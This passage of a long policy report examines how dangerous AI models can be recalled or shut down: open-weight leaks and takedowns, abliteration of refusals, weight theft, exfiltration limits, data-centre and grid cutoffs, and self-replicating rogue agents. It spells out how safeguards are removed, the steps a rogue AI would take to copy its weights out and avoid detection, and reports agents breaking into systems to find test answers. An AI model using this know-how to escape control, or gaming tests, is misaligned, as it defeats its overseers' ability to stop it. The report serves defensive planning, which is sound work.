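Anthropic also had to worry about investors, because it had just filed confidentially to go public. It later warned in its prospectus that government actions could reduce its revenue, disrupt its business and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

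Foreign politicians took the shutdown as a warning about relying on American AI. Al Carns, a British MP, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5 when it was shut down. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a country that depends on others for its technology can be "unplugged overnight".

The US government had the same worry about its own suppliers. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that a presidential memorandum issued a week before the order directed national security agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system their staff depended on.

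## What can be done about published, leaked or stolen weights

Anthropic could withdraw Claude Fable 5 in one evening because it needed only three cloud companies to cooperate. A developer that has published a model's weights can delete its own upload in seconds, but it can't delete other people's copies and usually doesn't know who has them.

### Why publication is irreversible

Developers usually publish weights by uploading them to a site such as Hugging Face. Anyone who downloads the file has a complete model that can run without contacting the site or the developer again. Many people keep a copy without planning to, because the software that loads a model often saves the file to disk. After one image generator disappeared from Hugging Face in 2024, Nair told users of the loading software Diffusers that the model should still work for anyone with a saved copy.

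Some users then upload the file again from their own accounts, which creates mirrors that the developer doesn't control. Others share it over BitTorrent, which lets people who download a file send pieces of it to each other. BitTorrent needs no central server, so a file stays available as long as the people online have all its pieces between them. The French developer Mistral published its first model this way in 2023, by posting a string of characters that BitTorrent software uses to find the file. 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot* reported that the model would readily discuss the benefits of ethnic cleansing. The headline was fair, since deleting Mistral's post wouldn't have stopped anyone from sharing the file.

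Users also change the weights. Some quantise them, which means storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Others fine-tune the model or merge it with another one. Each of these changes produces a new file, often with a new name, that may still have the dangerous ability. A search for the original's name or exact file would miss many of these derivatives. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) points out that people can repeatedly upload, download and modify them, and that each step makes it harder to tell who is responsible.

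The developer also can't force an update. A phone maker can send a security fix to its phones because they regularly check its servers for new software. A file of weights doesn't check for updates, so the old version keeps working even after the developer publishes a corrected one. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models come with "no undo button". According to Toh and Jain, once a copy has been downloaded, the developer can no longer monitor its use, limit requests, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse or discontinue the model.

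### Three attempted recalls

On February 24, 2023, Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA only to researchers who applied for access and agreed to a non-commercial licence, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. A week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. CyberScoop found the model easily available through several torrents, and one person asked Meta to add a torrent link to its page on the code-sharing site GitHub.

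Users put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta responded with takedown requests. Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated March 20, targeted one GitHub project, llama-dl. Meta said that most copies of the project also infringed its rights, so GitHub applied the notice to a network of 403 projects. But Meta sent the notice 17 days after the leak, and it had no effect on the torrents. In June, two US senators wrote that the model had become "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight", according to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), from Senator Josh Hawley's office. Meta published a better model, Llama 2, the following month, which gave people less reason to want the leaked one.

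Microsoft acted much faster with WizardLM-2, which its researchers published on April 15, 2024 and deleted within hours. According to Android Authority, they explained the next day that they had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, a required check for offensive output, because they weren't familiar with the new release process. By then several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again, as 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported.

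At least one company, OctoAI, was already running WizardLM-2 for its customers. OctoAI ran its own toxicity test, and its *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* invited readers to try the model even after Microsoft had withdrawn it. Another hosting company, Featherless, still listed the model in 2026 (*WizardLM-2-8x22B*, 2024). In July 2026, more than two years after the withdrawal, the Hugging Face mirror (*WizardLM-2-8x22B*) showed 9,808 downloads in the previous month.

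The third case is Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that the company Runway published in 2022. Stanford researchers found hundreds of images of child sexual abuse in a data set used to train it, and people were using the model to make more. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) asked Hugging Face why it still hosted the model, which users had downloaded more than 6 million times in the previous month. Around the end of August 2024, Runway's copy disappeared from the site. Hugging Face said it hadn't removed the model, and Runway didn't reply to questions, so its reasons are unknown.

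Civitai, another site for sharing image models, still had Stable Diffusion 1.5 and hundreds of derivatives. A mirror appeared on Hugging Face itself, with files dated September 6 and 7. In aki0327's *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, a user complained in July 2025 that Runway's page was missing, and another user pointed to the mirror. In November 2025, Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* showed 2.36 million downloads for the mirror.

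| Model | Withdrawal | Later record of copies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | Takedown requests in March 2023, after the leak | June 2023, three months after the leak |
| WizardLM-2 | April 2024, within hours of publication | July 2026, 27 months later |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | About the end of August 2024 | November 2025, more than 14 months later |

The last column gives the dates of particular records, and the copies probably lasted longer. Downloads of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell by about 60% between the two counts, but this is weak evidence that the removal worked. Better image models came out in the meantime, and a single program can download the same file many times.

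These cases may also make recall look harder than it would be in a real emergency. The hosting sites had little reason to search for mirrors of a language model just because its developer had skipped a test. They would probably try much harder if a model could help people make a pandemic virus, though they still couldn't delete copies on private disks.

### How users remove safeguards

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. If someone finds a way around the refusals in a model the developer serves, the developer can add a filter. With open weights, users can remove the refusals.

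The most popular recent method is abliteration, based on work that Andrew Arditi and colleagues published in 2024. They gave models harmful and harmless requests and compared the numbers the models computed internally. The difference between the two sets' averages is a direction, r, in the space of those numbers, and a model tends to refuse when its internal state points that way. Abliteration changes the weights so that the model can no longer move its internal state in that direction. If r has length 1, each relevant table of weights W becomes W − rrᵀW, which removes the part of its output that lies along r. The result is an ordinary weights file that anyone can share.

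Removing a model's safeguards takes little money or time. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. Some developers have tried to build safeguards that survive further training, but people can undo current versions in minutes with a few dozen training examples, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. Hugging Face listed about 600 abliterated models (models altered so that they stop refusing requests) in 2024 and more than 6,000 by May 2026, according to WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*.

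Abliteration removes a model's refusals without teaching it anything new. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for doing this, says that it just turns a model into an "answering machine". It is therefore more dangerous in a model that can already write working attacks than in one with little dangerous knowledge. In September 2026, Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. After the researchers removed its safety restrictions, the model complied with every harmful request in one set of tests.

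A developer therefore can't rely on safety tests of the version it published. Toh and Jain stress that a model can pass every test and still have derivatives that would fail, and nobody has to test the derivatives before using them.

### What takedowns achieve

Removing a model's page from a hosting site, as GitHub did for Meta, is usually the quickest way to make a dangerous model harder to get. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article for the news site Transformer, shows how limited the effect can be. In July, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. In early October, it took down a version of GLM-5.3 advertised in its name for "offensive cyber".

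The same creator, known as Audnai, still had another abliterated version of GLM-5.3 on the site, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. In Audnai's own tests, this version refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Other creators offered models explicitly for cyberattacks, including one that its creator said had produced working ransomware. Hugging Face didn't explain why it had removed one such model and left the others.

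One reported removal is very few compared with 6,500 models, though Hugging Face may have removed others without anyone reporting it, and many of the 6,500 are probably too weak to be dangerous. Its policy bans models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but a model without safeguards isn't necessarily designed for that. Security researchers, for example, sometimes need a model that will answer questions about attacks. The policy is easy to apply to a model advertised as a weapon, but after the model is removed, its creator can upload the same weights under a less revealing name.

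In 2025, under pressure from payment companies, the model-sharing site Civitai banned models that imitate real people and deleted at least 50,000 of them. Users had made many of these models to produce sexual images without consent. Users then moved more than 5,000 of the deleted models to Hugging Face under names such as "Test model", according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. They also built a separate website where people could look up a deleted model's new location.

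About a tenth of the deleted models reappeared on Hugging Face, and a person searching the site for a celebrity's name wouldn't have found them. The ban probably stopped many casual users, but it did little against the few hundred people who had organised to save the models.

The archive's users could look up a model by its hash, a short code calculated from the contents of a file. Exact copies have the same hash, so a hosting site could also use it to block re-uploads. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so this wouldn't catch quantised or fine-tuned copies. Tools that recognise a model's ancestry or a watermark in its weights should catch more copies, although people can get around them with some effort. The UK AI Security Institute thinks the main barrier is getting distribution sites to adopt these tools.

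The institute also recommends replacing a withdrawn model with a safer one, so that the dangerous version goes out of date sooner. This should work well on people who just want a good model, as long as the replacement is at least as useful for everything except the dangerous ability, but it won't work on people who want that ability.

### Hosting companies and licence claims

Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, which can shut down the copies they run and often have records of who used them. If the main hosting companies agreed to remove a dangerous model, most casual users would lose access to it.

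Some companies would not agree to stop offering a dangerous model. *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026) reports that Abliteration.ai began selling access to open-weight models without safeguards in September 2026. The company advertises to security testers and to people who need artificial training data, which are legitimate uses. But models without safeguards are its product, so it could not stop selling them without closing. Defenders might have to go instead to the companies that process its payments or supply its chips or network connection.

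A developer may be able to use its licence to press hosts to remove a model. Meta could send its notice to GitHub because it had never allowed the public to share LLaMA. Microsoft was in a weaker position with WizardLM-2, because the mirror on Hugging Face lists the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits copying and is irrevocable. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai published GLM-5.3 under terms close to the similarly permissive MIT licence, except for one clause with a $10 billion threshold. If Z.ai decided the model was too dangerous, it would have little legal basis for demanding that hosts remove it.

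Hosts may also hesitate if they don't know who owns a model. In 2022, Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take down Runway's release of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Stability AI had paid for the computing power used to train the model. Hugging Face's *Legal issue(s)* shows that staff marked the ownership as disputed while they waited for a formal legal request. Stability AI then withdrew its request, and the model stayed online for nearly two more years. In an emergency, a dispute like this could delay a takedown by days.

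Even a strict licence only affects people who care about breaking it. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes, although the licence forbade it. Licence claims are therefore most useful against established companies, which would often have cooperated anyway.

### Warning people and protecting what the model attacks

A developer can still publish a warning when it can't shut down any copies of a model. This should work best if the model is dangerous to the people running it. For example, if an open-weight model turned out to insert hidden flaws into the code it writes, most companies using it would replace it themselves once they knew. If the danger is misuse, criminals may learn from the warning which model to download. The developer could reduce this problem by telling software makers and security agencies first, and publishing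 the details only after they have had time to prepare.

Defenders can also protect the model's targets. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 wrote a working attack on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. An attacker can try again, and if each attempt had an independent 12% chance, at least one of ten would succeed with probability 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or about 72%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that fails to exploit a flaw once may fail every time, but 12% is still a high rate for an attack that is easy to repeat. Browser makers have usually fixed a flaw by the time it is widely known, so people who install updates are safe from that attack however many copies of the model exist.

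Closed models can give defenders some warning, because they usually gain a dangerous ability before open ones do. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the best open-weight model it had tested was four to seven months behind leading closed models in hacking. The gap had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Software makers can use closed models to find and fix flaws in their products before open models catch up, but they now have less time to do so.

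Some governments seem to have accepted that they can't keep these abilities from attackers. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was making cyberattacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes the warning to mean that the agencies no longer think AI hacking can be limited to well-meaning people.

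Patching helps less against other dangers. A factory may run old control software for years because stopping the machines to update it is expensive. If a model helps someone design a new virus, defenders need vaccines, which take much longer to make and distribute than a browser update.

### How much hardware a copy needs

Large models need expensive hardware, so it might seem that few people could run a dangerous one. How much memory a model needs depends on the number of weights and the number of bits used to store each one:

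memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

A model with a trillion weights at 4 bits each takes up 500 GB. One server with eight 80 GB chips has 640 GB of memory, so the model fits, with 140 GB left for the text it is processing. At 16 bits, the same model would take up 2,000 GB and need at least 25 such chips, or four servers.

Actual files are somewhat larger than this, because compressed formats store some numbers at higher precision. WizardLM-2 has 141 billion weights, which should take up about 70 GB at 4 bits, but the compressed copy on Hugging Face, *WizardLM-2-8x22B-GGUF*, takes up nearly 90 GB. If a trillion-weight model needed the same proportion of extra space, it would take up about 625 GB and barely fit on the server. Someone could use a smaller format or newer chips with more memory.

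The chips for such a server cost about $200,000, but a criminal gang could afford that or rent them instead. Users also find ways to run models on less hardware. Soon after the LLaMA leak, one person ran the 65-billion-weight version on a single Nvidia A100 chip, and the programmer Simon Willison ran the 13-billion-weight version on a MacBook Pro, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. At 16 bits per weight, the larger version would have needed 130 GB, more than the chip's memory could hold, so the first user must have compressed it or kept part of it elsewhere.

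An incomplete recall is less effective against a rogue AI than against ordinary misuse. Suppose that 10,000 servers around the world run a dangerous open-weight model, and a recall shuts down 99.9% of them. Nearly all users lose access, which would be an excellent result if the problem were teenagers making malware, but ten servers are still running. If a rogue AI controls one of them, it can keep working and copy the weights to new machines whenever it gets access to them.

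A rogue AI with one server is much weaker than one with thousands. It can run fewer agents at a time, and it has to pay for electricity or steal it. Removing the model from hosting companies would therefore make it harder for the AI to grow, even if this couldn't eliminate the AI. But measuring a recall's success by the share of users who have lost access can be misleading, because the recall could look nearly complete while the most dangerous copy is unaffected.

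### Leaks, theft and models that copy themselves

Closed weights can become as hard to recall as open ones if somebody takes a copy. How much the developer knows about the copy depends on who took it and why.

A leaker often wants other people to have the model, so the developer usually finds out quickly. In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's customers posted a compressed Mistral model online, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak within days. A mark hidden in the weights can help find the leaker. The LLaMA files on 4chan contained an identifier that could have led Meta to the person who received them, according to Analytics India Magazine. The torrent was still up several days later. The risk of being caught may discourage employees and customers from leaking weights, but a mark doesn't help recover copies that have already leaked.

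A thief has better reasons to keep quiet. A government that steals a model can run it on its own computers without sending requests to the developer's servers or posting anything online. The theft also leaves the original files in place, so the developer may not notice it. The developer would then have no reason to warn anyone, and if the stolen model later caused harm, investigators might suspect an open-weight model instead.

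A rogue AI could also copy its own weights out. It would need to:

1. get permission to read the weights, or break into the system that stores them
2. send hundreds of gigabytes out of the data centre without anyone stopping it
3. find a machine with enough memory, and pay for it or steal access
4. install the software that runs the model, and start it

Defenders can intervene at each step, but after the second, the developer no longer controls all the copies. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had some of the abilities needed, since they got into accounts at outside companies and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. At Hugging Face, they reached a limited set of internal data and several credentials, according to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face defends agentic AI attack with Z.ai's GLM 5.2*. OpenAI has not reported that the agents copied any weights. They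 were looking for test answers, and did not need to escape from OpenAI's computers to do that.

A developer that discovers a theft has roughly the same options as one that has published a dangerous model. It can warn people, help protect likely targets and ask the police or an intelligence agency to find the machines holding the weights. Unlike the publisher, it could still end the danger by having the copies seized if only a few people have them. This stops being realistic once someone posts the weights online.

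### Weight security and limits on outgoing data

Since a developer can do so little after a theft, most of its effort has to go into preventing one. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five security levels by the kind of attacker that each should usually stop:

| Level | Attacker that the defences should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
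| 3 | Criminal groups and dishonest employees |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

A developer at level 3 can expect to keep its model from most criminals but not from a determined government. A rogue AI is hard to place in this scheme because, like a dishonest employee, it already works inside the company and may have legitimate access to many systems, but it might also have the hacking skill of a state agency.

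RAND recommends keeping fewer copies of the weights and letting fewer people reach them. Developers can also limit how fast data leaves the systems that store the weights. Anthropic adopted limits of this kind in May 2025, because weights are very large compared with the text that a model normally sends to customers. The time needed to steal a file is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection:

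| Connection speed | 500 GB (4 bits per weight) | 2,000 GB (16 bits per weight) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 40 seconds | About 3 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 67 minutes | 4.4 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 4.6 days | 18.5 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 46 days | 185 days |

At 10 megabits per second, for example, transferring 500 GB (4 trillion bits) takes 400,000 seconds, or about 4.6 days.

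A limit this low can be practical because text takes up very little space. Suppose a model is answering 10,000 people at once and writes 50 tokens (short pieces of text) per second for each of them. At about 4 bytes per token, that is 2 million bytes, or 16 megabits, per second. A thief who used the whole connection would cut off every customer and attract attention immediately. If the thief used only 5% of it to stay hidden, stealing 500 GB would take 58 days. Images, large files and agents' internet traffic would require a higher limit, so a developer might keep the weights on separate machines that send out only text.

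The delay helps only if someone notices the transfer before it finishes. In July 2026, OpenAI's alert came six days after the break-in at Hugging Face ended. A thief sending out 500 GB at 10 megabits per second would have finished in less than six days. If staff notice in time, they can cut the connection and leave the thief with an incomplete file, which would probably be useless without a lot of further training.

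Attackers can shorten the transfer by compressing the weights further or using several connections at once, so the limit has to cover all data leaving the system and every place where the developer keeps a copy. It also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out of the building. A 500 GB model fits on an ordinary portable drive, and an employee with access to the machines could copy it there at full speed.

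## Cutting off hardware, networks and electricity

When nobody can withdraw a dangerous model, defenders can still close the accounts that rent its computers, disconnect those computers from the internet, or turn off their electricity. In their Brown University white paper, Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses on a six-rung ladder. Cutting the electricity comes last because it is the least precise and the most costly.

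| Rung | Who acts | Why it may fail | Narrow version | Broad version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection and monitoring | The developer, or the company using the model | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough | Watch one account | Watch all traffic |
| 2. Voluntary network disconnection, or cancelling passwords and keys | The developer or cloud company | The agent has accounts or keys that nobody knows about | Cancel one key | Cancel every key the company has issued |
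| 3. Shutting down the model | The developer | Copies are already running on machines the developer doesn't control | Stop one version | Stop every version |
| 4. Shutting down the data centre | The data centre's operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time | Turn off one chip | Turn off the whole data centre |
| 5. Compelled network disconnection | Companies that carry internet traffic, internet exchanges, or the data centre's operator | Many private companies have to act, one missed connection is enough for the agent, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested | Block one internet address | Cut off whole networks |
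| 6. Disconnection from the electricity grid | The utility, the grid operator or the government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad | Cut off one building | Cut off a whole district |

The last two columns apply Feldgoise and colleagues' distinction between narrow and broad measures. If defenders know only which building an agent is in, they may have to choose between turning off everything there and turning off nothing.

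Turning everything off is becoming more dangerous. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that AI is rapidly becoming integral to US critical infrastructure, and that organisations are adopting it faster than they can guard against the risks. A data centre running a rogue agent may also be running software for a water company or a hospital.

According to Colgan and colleagues, officials would need to cut power through the grid only if earlier measures had failed. That could happen because the developer was unwilling or unable to act, because the AI had turned the developer's own monitoring and passwords against it, or because people did not agree quickly enough that they had lost control. All of these are unlikely to happen at once by accident, but a capable AI could cause them by deceiving or threatening the people who would order the shutdown.

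### Cloud accounts, servers and chips

A cloud company can suspend a customer's account and stop every machine the account rents, usually without affecting anyone else. This works even on an open-weight model the company has never heard of. But an agent with several accounts can move its work when one is suspended, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face had got into accounts at four outside companies. Defenders should therefore try to have all known accounts suspended at the same time. They should also keep copies of the disks, which may contain clues to undiscovered accounts.

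If the agent isn't using a cloud account, or the cloud company won't help, someone in the data centre can turn off the servers. Many data centres rent space and power to companies that bring their own machines. The operator may not know what a tenant's server is doing, but it can still cut the power to that tenant's racks. It can do this between the backup generators and the servers, so the generators can't keep the servers running.

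Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, calls a local cutoff "probably technically trivial" in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* Vermeer thinks a worldwide cutoff would be almost impossible, and that companies have little incentive to use even a simple switch.

Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggests in the same article that every data-centre chip should be designed to stop working unless it receives a message from the authorities each minute. The authorities could then shut down machines whose owners refused to cooperate by withholding the messages, without visiting the building. But this would not work on chips already in use, and it would carry the same risks of outages and hacking as a developer's key server.

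### Disconnecting the network

An agent without a network connection can't attack anyone outside the building or copy itself to another building. Disconnecting the servers also leaves them running, so investigators can examine their memory, which they would lose by cutting the power.

The operator can unplug the network cables if it is willing. If it isn't, the authorities have to go to the companies that provide the connections. A large data centre may have lines from several companies, and the agent can stay online if the authorities miss one. It might also use a satellite or mobile phone connection that isn't on the building's plans.

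A disconnected agent can keep running on the machines it already controls, and it can go back online if someone restores the connection too early. Disconnecting it also doesn't affect any copies elsewhere. Disconnection is therefore most useful for containing an agent while staff find and stop the servers it is using.

### Why cutting the grid may not stop a data centre

Operators equip data centres to keep working through power cuts, usually with batteries that take over until generators start. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost grid power. This has happened on a large scale in northern Virginia, where data centres are unusually concentrated. *A New Threat to Power Grids* (Blunt and Hiller, 2026) reports that about 70 of them left the grid in July 2024, and that roughly 40 did so in February 2025 after a fault on a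 power line.

*Incident Review*, published by NERC, which oversees grid reliability in North America, found that data centres switched themselves to backup power during a grid disturbance in 2024, without anyone ordering them to. According to Power Magazine, their equipment typically counts voltage drops, and after three within a minute it keeps the site on backup until someone reconnects it by hand. About 1.26 gigawatts of demand stayed off the grid for hours.

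A larger event followed on July 22, 2026, when about 3,800 megawatts of demand moved to backup power after a fault on a single line. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, calls it the largest such transfer ever for PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States.

Data centres can run on backup power for days, as they did after a fire at a Virginia substation in the summer of 2025, according to a state regulator cited by Gottlieb in *Data Centers and Outages*. During a heatwave in July 2026, the US Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to run on their own generators to leave more power for home air conditioning, as Hale (2026) reported in *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*.

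If a utility deliberately disconnected a data centre, backup batteries and generators would keep it running. The authorities could block fuel deliveries and wait for the generators to run out, but an agent with a network connection could use that time to copy itself elsewhere.

Some data centres hardly use the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that one research firm tracks 12 projects with on-site power as their main supply and an announced capacity of about 10.6 gigawatts. Some of this may not get built, since a New Mexico official has already rejected a gas pipeline for one of the largest sites. Cutting off the gas might not stop such a data centre either. A small off-grid site in Virginia ran on diesel generators when its gas turbines failed for 24 hours.

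Suddenly disconnecting large data centres can also disturb the grid. In July 2026, one group of data centres took 2,970 megawatts of demand off the system. The voltage rose, and a second group with 1,099 megawatts disconnected in response, according to PJM. Cutting off one building would probably be harmless, but a utility that cut off a whole cluster at once might cause problems for other customers.

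Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut the electricity could fail. These include backup power, difficulty finding the building, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) describes the problem as mainly legal, because getting a court order could take long enough for an agent to copy itself to another site. Colgan and colleagues conclude that the grid is "at best a weak backstop". If a company refuses to act, they think a court order against the company is more realistic.

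They think the case for cutting power is strongest in mid-level emergencies, where a moderately dangerous system is running on machines that investigators have identified. Their example is the licensed hacking agent that its developer can't stop. In a much worse emergency, officials might ignore the legal obstacles. And if an agent can move to new machines faster than people can detect it and issue an order, cutting the power probably won't work.

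### What each release mode leaves available

| Release mode | Measures still available | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer-served | All six, with the developer in charge of the first three | The first three don't reach a copy that has left the developer's machines |
| Cloud-hosted | All six, mostly through the cloud company | The developer can't carry them out by itself |
| Customer-held | The customer can monitor and stop the model; others can cut its network or power | If the customer owns the building, nobody inside is independent of it; cutting the network doesn't stop an air-gapped model |
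| Open weights | Each holder can stop its own copies; others can close cloud accounts or cut off machines they have found | Nobody has a complete list of the machines |

How a model was released matters less once officials resort to cutting off hardware, networks or electricity. A utility cuts power to a building the same way whether the model running there is closed or open. But the developer of a closed model may know of every authorised copy, so officials can at least tell when they have cut off all of those.

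### Whether computing power gives a rogue AI away

All these measures depend on finding the machines. Some people expect this to be fairly easy, because the most capable models need expensive chips and a lot of electricity. Even if a rogue AI got into thousands of laptops, it couldn't run a trillion-weight model on any of them. It would need servers with eight or so high-end chips each, and most of those are in data centres whose operators know who their customers are.

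A rogue AI would also have to pay for chips or steal access to them. Suppose it runs 1,000 copies of itself, each on a server with eight chips. If it rents the chips at $2 an hour each, the bill is 8,000 × $2 × 24, or $384,000 a day. At 700 watts per chip, the chips alone use 5.6 megawatts. If a single customer were running all of them in one building, the operation would be hard to miss.

But the rogue AI could spread the same work over hundreds of accounts at dozens of companies. Each account would rent a few servers and keep them busy, as thousands of honest businesses do. Meters can show that a chip is working hard without showing what it is working on. Colgan and colleagues point out that running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so the sites that could host a rogue AI are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the sites that could have produced it.

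Governments could improve their chances by keeping track of where advanced chips are. RAND's 2025 study of loss-of-control emergencies recommends that they share more information and track computing resources. A register would help most with chips that are unaccounted for, such as a rack of smuggled processors in a warehouse, and much less with a rented server whose registered owner doesn't know that the customer is an AI.

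A smaller model makes the search harder still. In 2024, METR described the threat of "rogue replication", in which agents obtain computing resources and evade shutdown. At the time, nobody had shown an agent doing all of this without help. In 2025, *RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, tested the necessary skills separately with 201 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more likely than not to succeed within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks.

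By May 2026, AI agents could both break into a machine and set up a working copy of a model there. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told agents to do this. Among attempts in which the model did not refuse, Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6%, Opus 4.5 in 16% and Opus 4.6 in 81%. These models were released over nine months. They copied an open-weight model because they had no access to their own weights.

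The open-weight Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single chip, copied itself in 33% of attempts. In one test, the researchers gave it a single instruction and left it alone. It copied itself from a rented machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India, with each copy attacking the next machine. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, less time than Anthropic took to announce the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 after the government's order.

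The researchers had made the task easy, however, by giving each target a simple security flaw, no further defences and a suitable chip. In real life, an agent would have to find such machines among the great majority that have no such chip, and some of their owners would notice. Experts told Live Science that they worried more about criminals using AI agents than about agents acting on their own (*AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*). Jeffrey Ladish, director of Palisade Research, which ran the experiment, is more alarmed and thinks we are quickly getting to the point where "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI" (quoted by Landymore in *Be Fruitful and Multiply*).

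Whether a rogue AI spreads depends on how many new copies each copy makes before someone stops it. Suppose a copy makes one attempt an hour and 6% of its attempts succeed, the success rate at the third machine in another of the chain experiments. If defenders stop each copy after 10 hours, it makes 0.6 new copies on average, and the AI dies out. If they take 24 hours, it makes 1.44, and the AI keeps spreading. The break-even point is 1 ÷ 0.06, or just under 17 hours. The success rate would probably be much lower against real targets, which would give defenders more time, but an AI that hacked better or faster would give them less.

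Computing power use is a good way to detect a large rogue operation, but a poor way to detect a small one. A small operation is less dangerous at first, but it can steal money, rent more chips and install a stronger model if it finds one. Defenders have the best chance of stopping it when it is big enough to notice but still in few enough places to shut down.

### When copies have spread around the world

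*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those in which it would be "impossible". For the second kind, it recommends investing now in resilience, so that a rogue AI can attack fewer systems.

It may be hard to tell the two apart in an emergency. RAND found that AI companies had no consistent way to escalate a risk and no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that developers agree on procedures and practise them. It also warns that firewalls and malware detection may not be enough, and that containment may fail if the AI has already gained control of significant resources.

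Officials may not know that they are dealing with an AI. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack. They did not learn until the second turn, about a week later in the game, that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. Working out who was behind the attack emerged as a key need. A government that blames a rival state may prepare to retaliate against the country whose data centres it needs to have switched off.

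*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines measures the United States might take quickly and on its own against an AI that had spread worldwide and threatened human survival or the US government.

| Option | How it would work | Main doubt | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | Nuclear explosions at high altitude damage electronics on the ground | Buildings may protect the servers | Electricity and communications fail, and other nuclear powers may retaliate |
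| Withdrawing internet routes | The largest network companies stop announcing how to reach their networks | Most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and the AI may find other routes | Finance, public safety and other services lose their connections |
| Shutting down the domain name system | The servers at the top of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses stop answering | Stored records work for about a day, and an AI can use the numerical addresses directly | People can't reach most websites |
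| Disconnecting exchanges and undersea cables | Staff unplug the places where networks meet | There are more than 1,000 exchanges and 600 cables, as well as satellites and private links | Some regions may lose contact with the rest of the world |
| Releasing other AI systems | They take computing power from the rogue AI or remove it from machines | The rogue AI may defeat them | They may get out of control themselves |

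The electromagnetic pulse would be especially destructive, and its benefit is uncertain. Vermeer estimates that each explosion would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take 150 warheads. The pulse might wreck the power grid more reliably than the servers, which are often in buildings that partly shield them. Other countries could not easily tell the explosions from the start of a nuclear war.

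The United States would have the most leverage over the domain name system, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its top-level servers have their headquarters there. But losing the system wouldn't hinder an AI much, since it exists mainly because people find names easier to remember than numbers. The physical network also has bottlenecks. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 or 20 biggest exchanges and some key groups of cables could disrupt most internet traffic, though this would take a huge effort and traffic could still take other routes.

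Even a successful internet shutdown would leave every copy of the AI running. People would have to find and remove the copies without the internet to coordinate the search. With the economy at a standstill, they would also be under great pressure to restore the connection before they finished.

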